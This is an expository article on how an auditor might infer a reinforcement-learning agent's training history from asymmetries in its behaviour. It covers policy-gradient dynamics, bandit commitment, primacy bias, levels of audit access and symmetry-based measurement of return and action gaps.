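# Inferring how a reinforcement-learning agent was trained from asymmetries in its behaviour

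## What an auditor of a finished agent is trying to recover

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a maze or a video game, receives a number as a reward for what it does, and changes so that actions that led to reward become more likely. After training ends, the agent's habits still depend on how training went. One visible sign is asymmetry. An agent may solve a task well when approaching it from one side and badly from the other, even though the two sides are alike in every respect that matters.

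An auditor, meaning anyone who has to judge the agent without having trained it, might try to infer from such a quirk how the agent was trained. Perhaps training mostly began on the good side, and the bad side came late or never. If the inference works, the auditor learns something about the training that the developer may not have recorded or may not want to share, and perhaps also where the agent will fail. Whether it works is an open question, and most of the difficulty already appears in a very small example.

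### An agent that always turns left

In a hypothetical T-shaped maze, an agent walks up the stem to a junction. A reward of 1 lies three steps to the left, and another lies three steps to the right. The two halves of the maze are mirror images, yet the finished agent turns left every time.

A *state* is the situation the agent is in at one step, as the environment defines it; here it is simply the cell the agent occupies. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent chooses an action in each state. The usual notation is π(a|s), the probability of action a in state s. One run from a start to a reward is an *episode*. The *return* adds up the rewards still to come in the episode, with later ones counting for less:

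G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, an agent at the junction earns a return of 0.81 whichever way it turns, because the reward arrives on the third step. One cell to the left of the junction, continuing left earns 0.9, while turning back and going right earns about 0.73.

The *start-state distribution* is how often training episodes begin in each state. A *curriculum* is the order in which training presents tasks, levels or start states. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020), a survey, uses the term broadly enough to include schemes that only reorder experience from a single task. *Exploration* means trying actions that the current policy does not favour, to find out whether they yield more reward. An *exploration gap* is a set of states or actions that training visited rarely or never. The *random seed* is the number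 that fixes the chance events of a training run, from the network's initial weights to its exploratory moves. Changing only the seed may produce a different agent. An agent's *training history* includes all of these, along with the environments, the rewards and the experience the agent collected.

Now for the left turn. At least five histories would produce it.

1. Many training episodes began in the crossbar, to the left of the junction, where going left really is better. The network carried the habit over to the junction.
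2. For an early stage, a door blocked the right arm. By the time the developers opened it, the agent had all but stopped exploring.
3. During training the left reward was 1.1 and the right reward 1.0.
4. The rewards were equal and the agent began with no preference, but its first few successes happened to fall on the left, and each one made the next left turn likelier.
5. The network's random initial weights already leaned left. Left pays as well as right, so nothing in training corrected the lean.

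### Why reading backwards is harder

Predicting an agent's behaviour from its training history is easy in principle, because one can run the training and observe the result. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024), which discusses what auditors need to see, points out that one training procedure can yield many models that behave differently, depending on such things as the initial weights. But someone running the training can repeat it to see how much the results vary.

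Several training histories can produce the same agent, so an auditor can't always work back from the agent to the history that produced it. Suppose the first three histories produce a left-turner on almost every seed, and the last two on half of them. A single left-turning agent, which is usually all an auditor has, is then evidence for a systematic cause over an accident by about two to one, but it doesn't help distinguish among the first three histories. If ten agents trained by the same process on different seeds all turned left, the odds would rise to about a thousand to one.

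There is also the matter of what a finished agent contains. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the probability of a whole episode as a product. With the rewards left out, it is

p₀(s₀) · π(a₀|s₀) · P(s₁|s₀,a₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · P(s₂|s₁,a₁) · …

Here p₀ is the start-state distribution, π is the policy, and P describes how the environment moves from one state to the next. The auditor receives only π, and has to supply a start state and an environment to run the agent. The auditor can learn about the start-state distribution used in training only from its effects on π.

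That mark may be faint. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which proposed shifting the start states during training to speed up learning, observes that an optimal policy under one start-state distribution is also optimal under any other that covers the same states. So if training went perfectly, an auditor could not tell from the quality of the agent's behaviour how often episodes had started in each state. Real training is imperfect, so the agent may behave better in states where many episodes started than in states where few did. And where two actions are equally good, as at the junction, optimality does not determine which one the agent takes, so something in its training history must.

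Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward that would explain an agent's behaviour, has the same problem. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), a theoretical paper on attributing goals and beliefs to systems, calls this inference problem famously underspecified, even though information about the environment is usually available. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) defines the ambiguity precisely for rewards that depend on what happened earlier in an episode. Two such reward structures are policy-equivalent if the best policies for them produce the same behaviour in a given environment, so observing behaviour in that environment can't distinguish them.

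Rewards are only one part of a training history, so an auditor who wants to recover the whole history faces this ambiguity and several others. But an auditor of asymmetries can also use the agent's mistakes, whereas inverse reinforcement learning typically treats the agent as acting optimally. Those mistakes should reveal neglected starting states and gaps in exploration.

### What the auditor may want to know

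So far the auditor has wanted to recover the training history itself, including which start states, stages and rewards the developer used. That history matters to anyone who has to check a developer's account or assign responsibility for a failure.

Another auditor may only care where the agent is incompetent. Turning left at the junction loses the agent no reward, so it isn't evidence of incompetence. A better test is to start the agent one cell to the right of the junction and then one cell to the left. These are *equivalent situations*, meaning that a known symmetry of the task maps one onto the other, so equally good behaviour is possible in both. From the left cell, the agent collects its reward in two steps. If it wanders about from the right cell, or goes all the way to the left end, the auditor has found a *behavioural asymmetry*, a measured difference in action or return between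 equivalent situations. This one reduces the agent's return, and the auditor can find it without knowing how the agent was trained.

An auditor also wants to know what goal, if any, the agent is pursuing. If the maze had a lamp that stood at the left end in every training episode, "go left" and "go to the lamp" would have earned identical returns. Training would then have left the goal *underdetermined*, meaning that several goals fit the agent's experience equally well. The agent may be competent and still head for the wrong arm if someone moves the lamp.

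These three things don't always coincide. An agent that never entered the right arm may still cope there if its network generalises from the left, and an agent may do badly in a state it visited thousands of times. The training history is still useful even though testing finds failures directly, mostly because a realistic environment, unlike the T-maze with its dozen or so cells, has far too many states to test. A list of the regions neglected in training would be a good guide to which states to test first.

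### How much direct evidence there is

No published study appears to recover an agent's curriculum or start-state distribution from its final policy alone. The closest attempts come from privacy research, where researchers worry that a released agent might leak confidential information about its training.

*How You Act Tells a Lot* (2019) tried to infer the environment an agent had trained in by comparing the agent with *shadow policies*, which the investigator trains under known conditions. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Temporally Correlated Data in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gomrokchi, Amin and colleagues, 2021) tried to determine whether a given trajectory (a recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards) had been part of an agent's training data. Its method used only trajectories that the finished agent produced. In three simulated control tasks, it was more than 84 percent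 accurate on single trajectories and more than 97 percent accurate on groups of them.

In these experiments, agents that had earned more reward in training leaked more, which weakens the argument that good training erases its own traces. But the attacker had a lot of help. It knew the distribution of initial states, which is one of the things an auditor would like to find out, and it could train shadow models with the same training system. It also needed to have the trajectory already, and recognising a piece of experience is much easier than reconstructing it from nothing.

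The rest of the evidence comes from experiments on exploration, tests of agents on unfamiliar levels, research on training one model to imitate another, and studies of where language models get their habits. This work also had other aims, so applying any of it to an audit takes an extra step of inference.

### Levels of access

How much an auditor can recover depends on what the developer provides, and the usual labels for levels of access are used inconsistently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses "white-box" for full access to the model itself and puts training data and documentation in a separate class, "outside-the-box". *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) includes the training data in white-box access. Cen and Alur include the training procedure but typically not the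 data. It is therefore safer to state what the auditor has been given than to rely on a label.

With *behaviour only*, the auditor puts the agent in situations and watches what it does. Cen and Alur regard this as the minimum for a meaningful audit because the evidence concerns the model at issue, though a trained model alone gives no insight into its developers' process and reasoning. How much the auditor can learn depends heavily on who picks the situations. If the agent always starts at the foot of the stem, the auditor will only ever see left turns, but an auditor who can place it in the right arm may learn more in one episode.

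*Action probabilities* also show how strongly the agent prefers each action. If the deployed agent always takes its most likely action, a policy that gives left a probability of 0.51 looks the same as one that gives it 0.99. If the agent samples its actions instead, the auditor can estimate the probabilities by observing repeated choices in the same situation. The clearest measure of how much probabilities help an auditor comes from image classifiers. In *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks*, Oh, Augustin and colleagues (2017) trained thousands of networks to read handwritten digits, varying twelve features of their design and training. They then trained another network to predict those features from a classifier's outputs on 100 images.

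| What the guessing network saw | Average over twelve features | Which portion of the training images the classifier had used |
|---|---|---|
| Full probabilities | 73.4% | 90.0% |
| Top answer only | 39.5% | 30.7% |
| Chance | 34.9% | 14.3% |

When Oh and colleagues constructed a special image for each feature, the average from top answers alone rose to 52.7 percent, so a well-designed test situation can make up for some of the missing access. These percentages are for digit readers built on one basic design, and there is no reason to expect the same figures for agents in mazes. The general pattern recurs in language models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found traces of specific training prompts in the released model. Paraphrasing could make these traces harder to detect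 from output text, but an auditor with output probabilities or weights could still detect them.

*Weights* are the numbers inside the network. States share them, so an update for one state can change the behaviour in others. This makes exploration gaps harder to find than in a plain lookup table, where the entries for unvisited cells would still hold their initial values. Training still leaves traces in the weights. *Classifying the classifier* (Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues, 2020) trained 16,000 small image networks under varied settings and then predicted the settings from the weights. The predictions were fairly accurate for the dataset, the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) and the initialisation, but not for the batch size. Initialisation left one of the strongest traces. However, the study predicted only which of four general schemes was used to draw the initial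 weights, and an auditor who suspects the fifth history, the accidental lean, needs to recover the particular draw.

An auditor could trace the agent's lean to the left through *checkpoints*, which are copies of the weights saved during training. A copy from before the first update would show whether the lean was there from the beginning, and one from just before the door opened would show how firm the habit had become. Eilertsen and colleagues saved 20 snapshots per network and could see the trace of the initialisation fade, fastest in the layers nearest the input and the output.

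*Training logs* record the start states, levels, rewards and seed. If the logs are complete, the auditor can read the training history instead of inferring it. The other questions remain open. For example, a log may show that the agent never entered the right arm, but the auditor still has to test the agent to find out what it does there.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that weights, checkpoints and training records last longest and often explain most, but usually remain with the developer, and that an outside investigator who has only outputs can draw only low-confidence conclusions. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that outside evaluators of leading AI models are often restricted to querying them and receive limited, often unverifiable, technical information. They also distinguish access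 to a model from information about it. A developer could disclose the start states, the curriculum and the seed without releasing any weights, and an auditor would learn more about the training from that disclosure than from the weights. The auditor would still have to decide whether to believe it, but checking a stated history against the agent's behaviour is much easier than deriving one from scratch.

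## How uneven exploration becomes a lasting habit

A reinforcement-learning agent collects its own training data. Its policy determines which states it reaches and which actions it tries there, and the results determine how the policy changes. A small early preference can therefore leave the agent with too little data about the alternatives to change that preference. How long the preference lasts depends on the learning algorithm and the network, and to a surprising degree on chance.

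### What one update does

The easiest policy to analyse is a table. For each state s and action a, it holds a number θ(s,a), called a *logit*, and the *softmax* formula turns logits into probabilities:

π(a|s) = exp θ(s,a) / Σ_b exp θ(s,b)

*Policy gradient* methods nudge the logits in the direction that raises the expected return fastest. For this table, *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives the gradient as

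∂V/∂θ(s,a) = 1/(1 − γ) · d(s) · π(a|s) · A(s,a)

V is the expected return from the start states used in training. d(s) is the share of time the agent spends in state s, with later steps counting for less. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) defines this share so that it depends on both the start-state distribution and the policy. A(s,a) is the *advantage*, the extra return from taking action a now and then following the policy, compared with following the policy now as well.

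These factors multiply, so a zero in any of them means no update. In a state that training never reaches, d(s) is zero and the logits keep their initial values. (If those were all equal, the agent still picks at random there, which makes random-looking behaviour one possible sign of an unvisited state.)

The T-maze shows how the factors combine. One cell to the right of the junction, the returns are again 0.9 for continuing right and about 0.73 for turning back. If the agent does each half the time, its expected return from that cell is about 0.81, and going right has an advantage of about 0.09. Multiplying this advantage by the action's probability of 0.5 gives 0.043. If the agent instead arrives with a strong leftward habit and goes right only once in a hundred times, the advantage of going right nearly doubles to 0.17, but the product falls to 0.0017. The correction is then about 25 times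 weaker, even though the agent's behaviour is much worse.

An agent that turns left at the junction seldom enters the right arm, so d(s), which measures how often the agent visits state s, shrinks there too. Starting some episodes in the right arm would raise d(s) there again, but the action's low probability would still slow the correction.

### What a network does where training never went

A neural network, unlike a table, shares its parameters across states, and it usually has far fewer parameters than there are states. As Tavakoli, Levdik and colleagues (2018) point out in *Exploring Restart Distributions*, making one state's estimate more accurate therefore often makes others less accurate. Training gives the most weight to the states the agent visits most, so changing the start states changes which estimates are accurate, and may change the final policy.

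So the network does something in the right arm even if training never went there, and what it does depends on how the learning algorithm extends the policy beyond its data. *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (Razin, Alexander et al., 2024) works this out exactly for a simple control problem. The state x is a list of D numbers, and the goal is to bring all of them to zero. At each step the controller applies a control u = Kx, and the state becomes Ax + Bu. Training adjusts the matrix K, starting from zero, but uses too few start states to cover every direction in the D-dimensional space. Infinitely many matrices K are therefore perfect on the training starts but differ arbitrarily in the remaining directions.

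Razin and colleagues proved that which of them policy gradient produces depends on the states the system visited during training. The controller learns nothing in directions at right angles to all of those states, and its output there is exactly zero. In one of their examples, A and B both leave their input unchanged. Training then stays within the directions spanned by the start states, so the controller does nothing from a new start state at right angles to them.

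In another example the system itself rotates the state through all D directions in turn. A single start state now exposes the controller to everything, and its excess cost from unseen starts is at most

4(D − 1)² / (H + D)²

of the cost of a controller that learned nothing about them, where H is the length of an episode. With five dimensions and 20 steps, that is about 10 percent. Their experiments found the same dependence on exploration in non-linear systems with neural-network controllers.

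This complicates an auditor's job, because both examples can use the same start state, yet one controller fails from other states while the other copes fairly well. An agent's competence is better evidence of which states it passed through than of which states its episodes began in, and how much those differ depends largely on the environment.

### A bandit with three arms

An agent can also settle on a bad action in a state it visits constantly. Researchers study this with a *bandit*, a problem with one state and several actions, or "arms", each of which gives a reward and ends the episode.

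Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, used a bandit whose three arms always pay 1, 0.7 and 0. The agent starts with logits of 0, 3 and 5, so it picks the best arm 0.6 percent of the time, the second-best 11.8 percent and the worthless one 87.6 percent. They trained it with *natural policy gradient*, a variant that makes larger updates for rarer actions. After the agent pulls arm a and receives reward r, the logit changes by

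α(r − b) / π(a)

Here α is the step size, 0.025 in this experiment, and b is a *baseline*, a number the algorithm subtracts from every reward. Baselines are a standard way to reduce noise in training without changing the average update.

Chung and colleagues tried several baselines, but the arithmetic is easiest with b = 0. Pulling the worthless arm then changes nothing. Pulling the second arm raises its logit by about 0.15 at first. A single pull of the best arm would raise its logit by 4.2 and its probability from 0.6 percent to about 29 percent. The outcome therefore depends on whether the agent tries the best arm before the second arm becomes so probable that the agent rarely tries anything else.

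Among pulls that land on one of these two arms, the chance of landing on the second is exp θ₂ / (1 + exp θ₂), which starts at 95 percent and rises with every pull. Multiplying these chances over an endless run of pulls gives about 0.44, so about 44 percent of agents would never try the best arm. They would end up collecting 0.7 per pull forever, even though they could have earned 1 at every step of training.

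In their experiment, Chung and colleagues computed the baseline that minimises the noise and then shifted it up or down by a half. The two shifted baselines produce equally noisy updates, but some of the 15 runs with the lower one settled on the 0.7 arm, while all 15 with the higher one found the best arm. Almost any reward exceeds a low baseline, so the agent tends to repeat whatever it just did, which they call *committal* behaviour. A baseline between 0.7 and 1 avoids this because every pull then raises the best arm's odds, but setting one requires knowing roughly what rewards the two best arms give.

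Step size also matters. On a two-armed bandit with a baseline of −1, the agent settled on the worse arm in 5, 14 or 22 of 100 runs, depending on which of three step sizes it used. Whatever the baseline, the policy provably converges to the best arm if the agent keeps trying every arm often enough and the algorithm corrects for the extra sampling.

Chung and colleagues found the same effect when the agent had to navigate a ten-by-ten grid divided into four rooms. The agent started in one room, the two adjacent rooms held goals worth 0.3 and 0.6, and the farthest room held a goal worth 1. With low baselines, the agent's choices became predictable sooner and its policy tended to end up worse. With the lowest baseline, it got stuck on a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. Every run began in the same room, so an auditor would be wrong to attribute the different outcomes to different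 start states.

### Committal rate

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, turned the idea of commitment into a number. Suppose that the agent happens to pick the same action a at every step. Its probability π(a) will usually rise towards 1, and the question is how fast. The *committal rate* is the largest κ for which

t^κ · (1 − π_t(a))

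stays bounded as the number of steps t grows. A rate of 1 means that the probability left over for other actions shrinks like 1/t. An infinite rate means that it shrinks faster than any power of t, for instance by half at every step.

A rate of 1 turns out to be the dividing line, and two products show why. If the leftover probability is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, the chance that the agent repeats the action n times in a row is

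1/2 · 2/3 · 3/4 · … · n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1)

which goes to zero. Sooner or later the agent tries something else. If the leftover probability is 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, the chance is

1/2 · 3/4 · 7/8 · …

and this levels off at about 0.29. In that case, more than a quarter of agents would repeat the action forever, however bad it was.

Mei and colleagues proved that an algorithm is certain to find the best action only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every worse action. Natural policy gradient has an infinite rate, so it can get stuck on a worse action if it samples that action repeatedly early on. Plain softmax policy gradient has a rate of exactly 1. A rate of at most 1 isn't sufficient, since an algorithm that never updates has a rate of 0 and learns nothing. The analysis also assumes that each action's reward is free of noise, which Mei and colleagues acknowledge as a significant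 limitation.

These results matter in practice because TRPO and PPO, two widely used training algorithms, derive from natural policy gradient. Mei and colleagues argue that the results explain why the same algorithm can do well on one random seed and badly on another, and that developers can compensate by training several agents and keeping the best. An auditor should bear in mind that this selection removes agents stuck on a clearly worse action, but not an agent that always turns left at a junction where both sides give the same reward.

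*Small steps no more* (2025) proved that plain softmax policy gradient on a bandit converges to the best arm with probability 1 at any constant learning rate. Earlier proofs needed tiny or shrinking learning rates. Intuitively, as an action's probability nears 1, the updates from choosing it again shrink towards zero, which leaves the other actions enough probability to keep being chosen.

The theorem assumes a single state, a table of logits, bounded rewards and no two arms with the same average reward. It also describes only what happens in the limit, as training continues forever. *Small steps no more* includes simulations of a million steps on a four-armed bandit, with ten runs at each learning rate. Every run converged at rates of 1 and 10, but one run at a rate of 100 and three at 1,000 were still stuck near a worse arm. A released agent has had a finite amount of training, so an auditor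 could encounter one that is still stuck even where the theorem applies.

### Underestimates go untested

The agent described so far gets stuck without being mistaken about anything. Many agents also estimate how good each option is, and uneven sampling biases those estimates in a predictable direction.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, described this in people and organisations and called it the *hot stove effect*. Learners correct an overestimate because they keep choosing the option, but an underestimate persists because they avoid it. This biases them against options that happened to look bad early on, particularly risky and unfamiliar ones. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, showed that sampling an option less often is enough to cause the bias, even if the learner doesn't avoid it completely.

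In Denrell's example, an option has payoffs that average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. The learner samples it twice. If the average is positive, the learner takes ten more samples, and otherwise only one more. The final estimate is the simple average of all the samples.

After a good start, the first two samples make up 2 of 12 observations, so on average the early error shrinks to a sixth of its size. After a bad start they make up 2 of 3, and two-thirds of the error remains. The average of two samples is typically off by 0.56 in one direction or the other, and both directions are equally likely. The expected final estimate is therefore

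½ · (0.56 · 1/6) − ½ · (0.56 · 2/3) ≈ −0.14

Nearly 59 percent of such learners end up underestimating the option, although all of them averaged the data correctly. The bias grows with the variability of the payoffs and shrinks as they collect more samples. Bayesian learners, who account for sample size, are right on average, but most of them still underestimate the option.

In the T-maze, the first few trips into the right arm might go badly because the agent still moves clumsily and runs out of time. If it then mostly goes left, its movement improves, but its low estimate of the right arm still reflects its early clumsiness. An auditor who can read the agent's value estimates might therefore expect them to be too low on the neglected side. This prediction is extrapolated from a theory of sampling, and a neural network that shares weights between the two arms could behave differently.

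### One-sided agents from evenly spread starts

The closest match to the left-turning agent comes from the 2017 work on reverse curricula, in which episodes start near the goal and the starting points gradually move outwards. For comparison, the researchers also trained agents in the ordinary way. In one task, a simulated point had to reach a goal at the end of a G-shaped maze, and episodes began uniformly at random across all the free space. According to an appendix, the results varied a great deal between runs because some agents had learned to reach the goal only from one side.

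The researchers trace this to the first batches of data. TRPO, the algorithm they used, collects a batch of episodes with the current policy, updates the policy and throws the batch away. Each batch held 50,000 steps and an episode could last up to 500, so when almost every attempt failed, a batch contained only about a hundred episodes. The few that reached the goal could easily all have come from the same side. The update then pushed the network to move in that direction from everywhere in the maze.

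When an agent has only a few early successes, they can easily all come from one side by chance. If successes are equally likely from either side, the probability of this is 1 in 4 with three successes and 1 in 512 with ten. Starting episodes near the goal produces more early successes and spreads them more evenly around the goal. In the experiments, agents that started that way did better and varied less from run to run.

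Here, the agent's asymmetry reflects where its early successes in training happened, which the developers didn't choose and may not have recorded. This complicates inferring start states from behaviour, because someone who saw that the agent was better on one side could easily conclude, wrongly, that training mostly began there.

The evidence is fairly thin. The appendix gives this explanation for a noisy learning curve, but it doesn't report how many agents were one-sided or test it by changing which successes came first. Still, the explanation fits the update rule, and it shows that uneven competence can arise from perfectly even starts.

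### Early experience that later data fails to correct

The one-sided agents later trained with starts on both sides, so they could in principle have recovered. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) helps explain why an agent might not. It describes the *primacy bias*, a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that damages later learning.

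Nikishin and colleagues demonstrated this effect with a simulated four-legged robot learning to run. One agent trained normally. Another collected 100 data points, updated its networks on them 100,000 times and then trained normally. After almost a million further steps, it still hadn't recovered. They found similar damage at more realistic settings, where an agent that made nine updates per step, rather than the default of one, also performed badly.

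A freshly initialised agent given all the data from this failing agent learned quickly and approached the best possible performance. The first agent had collected everything it needed but could not learn from it. So poor performance in some region doesn't prove that training neglected it, because the agent may have visited the region many times but too late to learn from it.

To fix this, they periodically reinitialised some or all of the network's layers while keeping the stored experience. This raised typical scores by between a quarter and a third for all three algorithms they tested, though it didn't help on some tasks because the agent didn't have the problem there. Such resets presumably also erase some of the evidence an auditor would look for.

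These experiments measured return, and none compared mirror-image situations, so they didn't test the natural guess that early experience on one side produces a lasting one-sided weakness.

The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that researchers have since moved from explaining the effect by early overfitting to causes they can measure inside the network, such as units that stop responding and weights that grow too large. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025) attributes the bias to the network reusing the features it learned first. As weights grow, an update of the same size changes them proportionally less, so old features become harder to replace. Temporarily raising the learning rate relative to the size of the weights helped networks overcome the influence of their early data, including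 in reinforcement learning.

Network size probably matters too. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) trained language models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters on one kind of data and then another, and found a stronger bias in the smaller models. The larger models seemed to use more separate sets of internal units for the two kinds of data. If the same holds for agents, early training may leave weaker traces in large networks, but nobody appears to have tested this.

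For a language model, the early experience is the text it learned from before reinforcement learning began. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, first studied this in a small image classifier they could fully control. They trained it on handwritten digits, some much more common than others, and then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. The more uneven the digit frequencies in the first stage, the longer the network took to master the rare digits in the second. The range of images it could classify correctly in several attempts also shrank, which did not happen when reinforcement learning began from random weights.

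Language models learning mathematics showed a similar pattern. Reinforcement learning mostly improved performance on problems that the model could already often solve. On a set of olympiad problems, the original model solved 68.8 percent at least once in 128 attempts. Further training on easy problems lowered this to 66.4 percent, and training on hard ones raised it to 69.9 percent. These differences are small, but their direction is consistent with the policy gradient, which gives almost no reinforcement to answers that the model almost never produces.

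### When the traces vanish

If every state has some chance of starting an episode, the table-based softmax policy converges to an optimal one, and *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* proves that its shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/t. That result assumes exact gradients, so it doesn't cover the random sampling that left the bandit agents stuck. For a table that stores action probabilities instead of logits, *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* proves that a small enough gradient means a nearly optimal policy, provided that the policy visits the states an optimal one would visit. Without that coverage, the gradient may be small only because the agent has stopped exploring. With logits, it may also be small because the agent rarely tries the better action, as in the right arm of the T-maze.

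Full coverage therefore erases the difference between a well-visited side and a poorly visited one eventually, but this can take a very long time. Mei and colleagues note that the constant in the 1/t rate may grow exponentially with the number of states, so a realistic agent could finish training with most of its unevenness intact. The difference can also persist if the network is too small to represent the best policy everywhere, because its errors will tend to be concentrated where visits are rare.

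The design of the policy can also hide uneven training. The controllers that Razin and colleagues analysed compute u = Kx, so reversing the sign of the state reverses the control. A controller trained only from state x therefore handles −x equally well. An auditor comparing its behaviour from x and −x would find perfect symmetry, and might wrongly conclude that training had covered both.

The direction of an asymmetry alone doesn't reveal the order of training, because later training can erode earlier skills. When Nguyen and colleagues trained their digit classifier mainly on the rare digits, it improved on them and gradually got worse at the common ones it had learned first. An agent trained on the right arm and then for a long time on the left could likewise lose its skill on the right. That would make the side it learned first the weaker one, the opposite of what the primacy bias would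 produce.

Traces of uneven exploration vanish only where there is a single best action. At the junction of the T-maze, left and right earn the same return, so both have an advantage of zero and the expected update is zero, whatever the agent's current preference. Individual samples may still change that preference. With two actions, no baseline and a reward of r, a left turn taken with probability p raises the gap between the two logits by 2η(1 − p)r, where η is the learning rate, and a right turn lowers it by 2ηpr. Weighted by how often each turn happens, these changes cancel exactly, so the preference drifts at random with no tendency to return to even. *Small steps no more* excludes ties from its theorem, and a proof that covered them would still show only that the agent ends up choosing good actions, which both turns are here. Training is least able to remove a preference that does not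 lower the agent's return, and an auditor who compares only returns will miss it.

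## Measuring asymmetry between equivalent situations

An auditor can measure a behavioural asymmetry by putting the agent in two equivalent situations and comparing the results. Software testers call this kind of check *metamorphic testing*, and use it when they don't know a program's correct output but do know how the outputs for two related inputs should differ. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026) note in *Gimitest*, a paper on a tool for testing reinforcement-learning agents, that a violation of the expected relation proves a fault, but a pass doesn't prove correctness. For example, an agent that fails equally badly in both halves of a maze would pass.

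Even a violation of symmetry needs careful interpretation in agents, because it may not reduce the return. The agent that always turns left at the junction of the T-maze, for example, breaks the mirror relation but loses no return. The auditor therefore needs separate measures of asymmetry in returns and in actions.

### Checking that the task is symmetric

A symmetry of a task consists of two maps. L turns each state into its counterpart, and K does the same for actions. In the T-maze, L reflects the agent's position across the stem and K swaps left and right. The pair is a symmetry if, for every state s, action a and next state s′,

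P(L[s′] | L[s], K[a]) = P(s′ | s, a)

r(L[s], K[a]) = r(s, a)

The first condition covers the dynamics and the second covers the rewards. *Leveraging Symmetry in RL-based Legged Locomotion Control* (Su, Huang et al., 2024) adds a third, that training episodes start equally often in s and L[s]. An auditor should leave out this third condition, because whether it holds is one of the things the auditor is trying to find out. The first two already guarantee that the best achievable return is the same from both states.

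The state must contain everything that matters to the task, including the goal. If a robot is told to turn left, its counterpart needs to be told to turn right.

With a simulator, the auditor can check both conditions directly by taking action a from s and action K[a] from L[s], and comparing the rewards and the next states. The check should cover many states, because symmetries often fail only in places. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments*, give the example of a move that works until someone rotates the whole situation by 90 degrees, when it runs into an obstacle. They average the task over its supposed symmetry and measure how far the real task is from that average at each state and action:

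ε_R(s,a) = |r(s,a) − r̄(s,a)|

ε_P(s,a) = ½ Σ |P(s′|s,a) − P̄(s′|s,a)|

The bars mark the averages, and the sum runs over next states. If the left reward in the T-maze is 1.1 and the right one is 1.0, the average is 1.05. Then ε_R is 0.05 at the two ends and zero everywhere else, so the auditor can see where the symmetry fails.

### The two formulas

The *return gap* is the difference in average return between the two situations:

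D_G(s) = |Ḡ(s) − Ḡ(L[s])|

Ḡ(s) is the average return over repeated runs from s. The *action gap* compares the mirrored action with the action the agent takes in the mirrored state:

D_A(s) = ‖K[π(s)] − π(L[s])‖²

Here π(s) is the action itself, written as a list of numbers, such as the commands to a robot's joints. If the agent chooses from a short list of actions, the auditor can compare probabilities instead. *Augmenting learning using symmetry in a biologically-inspired domain* (Mishra, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2019) defines a symmetric policy as one that gives a mirrored action in a mirrored state the same probability as the original action in the original state. The action gap is then half the sum of the absolute differences between those probabilities, and it ranges from 0 to 1.

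Suppose the T-maze agent goes left from everywhere. From one cell left of the junction, its return is 0.9, and from one cell right, it is about 0.73, so the return gap is 0.17 and the action gap is 1. At the junction, the return gap is zero, but the action gap is still 1.

The order of operations in the second formula matters. An older version compares π(s) with K[π(L[s])], which works for reflections because reflecting something twice restores it. *Addressing imperfect symmetry* (Abreu, Reis and Lau, 2023) points out that this version fails for most rotations. If L and K are quarter turns, it turns the action twice, and a perfectly symmetric policy appears to be off by half a turn.

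Both formulas compare one situation with its counterpart, rather than an agent's left leg with its right leg during a single run. Mishra and colleagues note that a symmetric policy can produce either a walk, in which the legs alternate, or a gallop, in which the two sides move together.

The action gap also depends on which states the auditor samples. If they come from the agent's own runs, some of their counterparts may be states the agent never reaches, where odd actions don't hurt its performance. Because the gap is measured in squared action units, a value such as 0.4 is hard to interpret until the auditor has measured the gap for another policy on the same task.

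### How many runs, and how many agents

If the agent and the environment are both deterministic, one run from each situation is enough. Otherwise the number depends on how noisy the returns are. By a standard rule, an auditor has about an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference d, at the usual 5 percent significance level, with

n ≈ 16σ²/d²

runs on each side, where σ is the standard deviation of the return. For a success rate near one half, this comes to 400 runs for a difference of ten percentage points, 1,600 for five and 40,000 for one. Giving both sides the same random disturbances, suitably mirrored, usually reduces the number.

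If the auditor reports the largest difference among the situations' averages, noise alone makes it positive, and comparing more situations tends to make it larger. For a perfectly symmetric agent, the largest difference is typically 1.1 standard errors with two situations, 2.1 with four and 2.8 with eight.

All these runs describe one trained agent. *AdaStop* (2023), a method for comparing learning algorithms, separates evaluation episodes from repeated training. Each seed produces one policy, and all of that policy's episodes are combined into one score. Twenty thousand episodes of one agent are therefore a single observation of the process that trained it. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how the number of seeds determines the chance of a statistical error when comparing algorithms.

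To find out whether a training process favours one side, an auditor would have to train several shadow policies and record the direction of each one's asymmetry. If the process favoured neither side, three policies would still all lean the same way a quarter of the time, so three seeds, a common number in robotics papers, are too few to tell. Six policies would all lean the same way only one time in 32.

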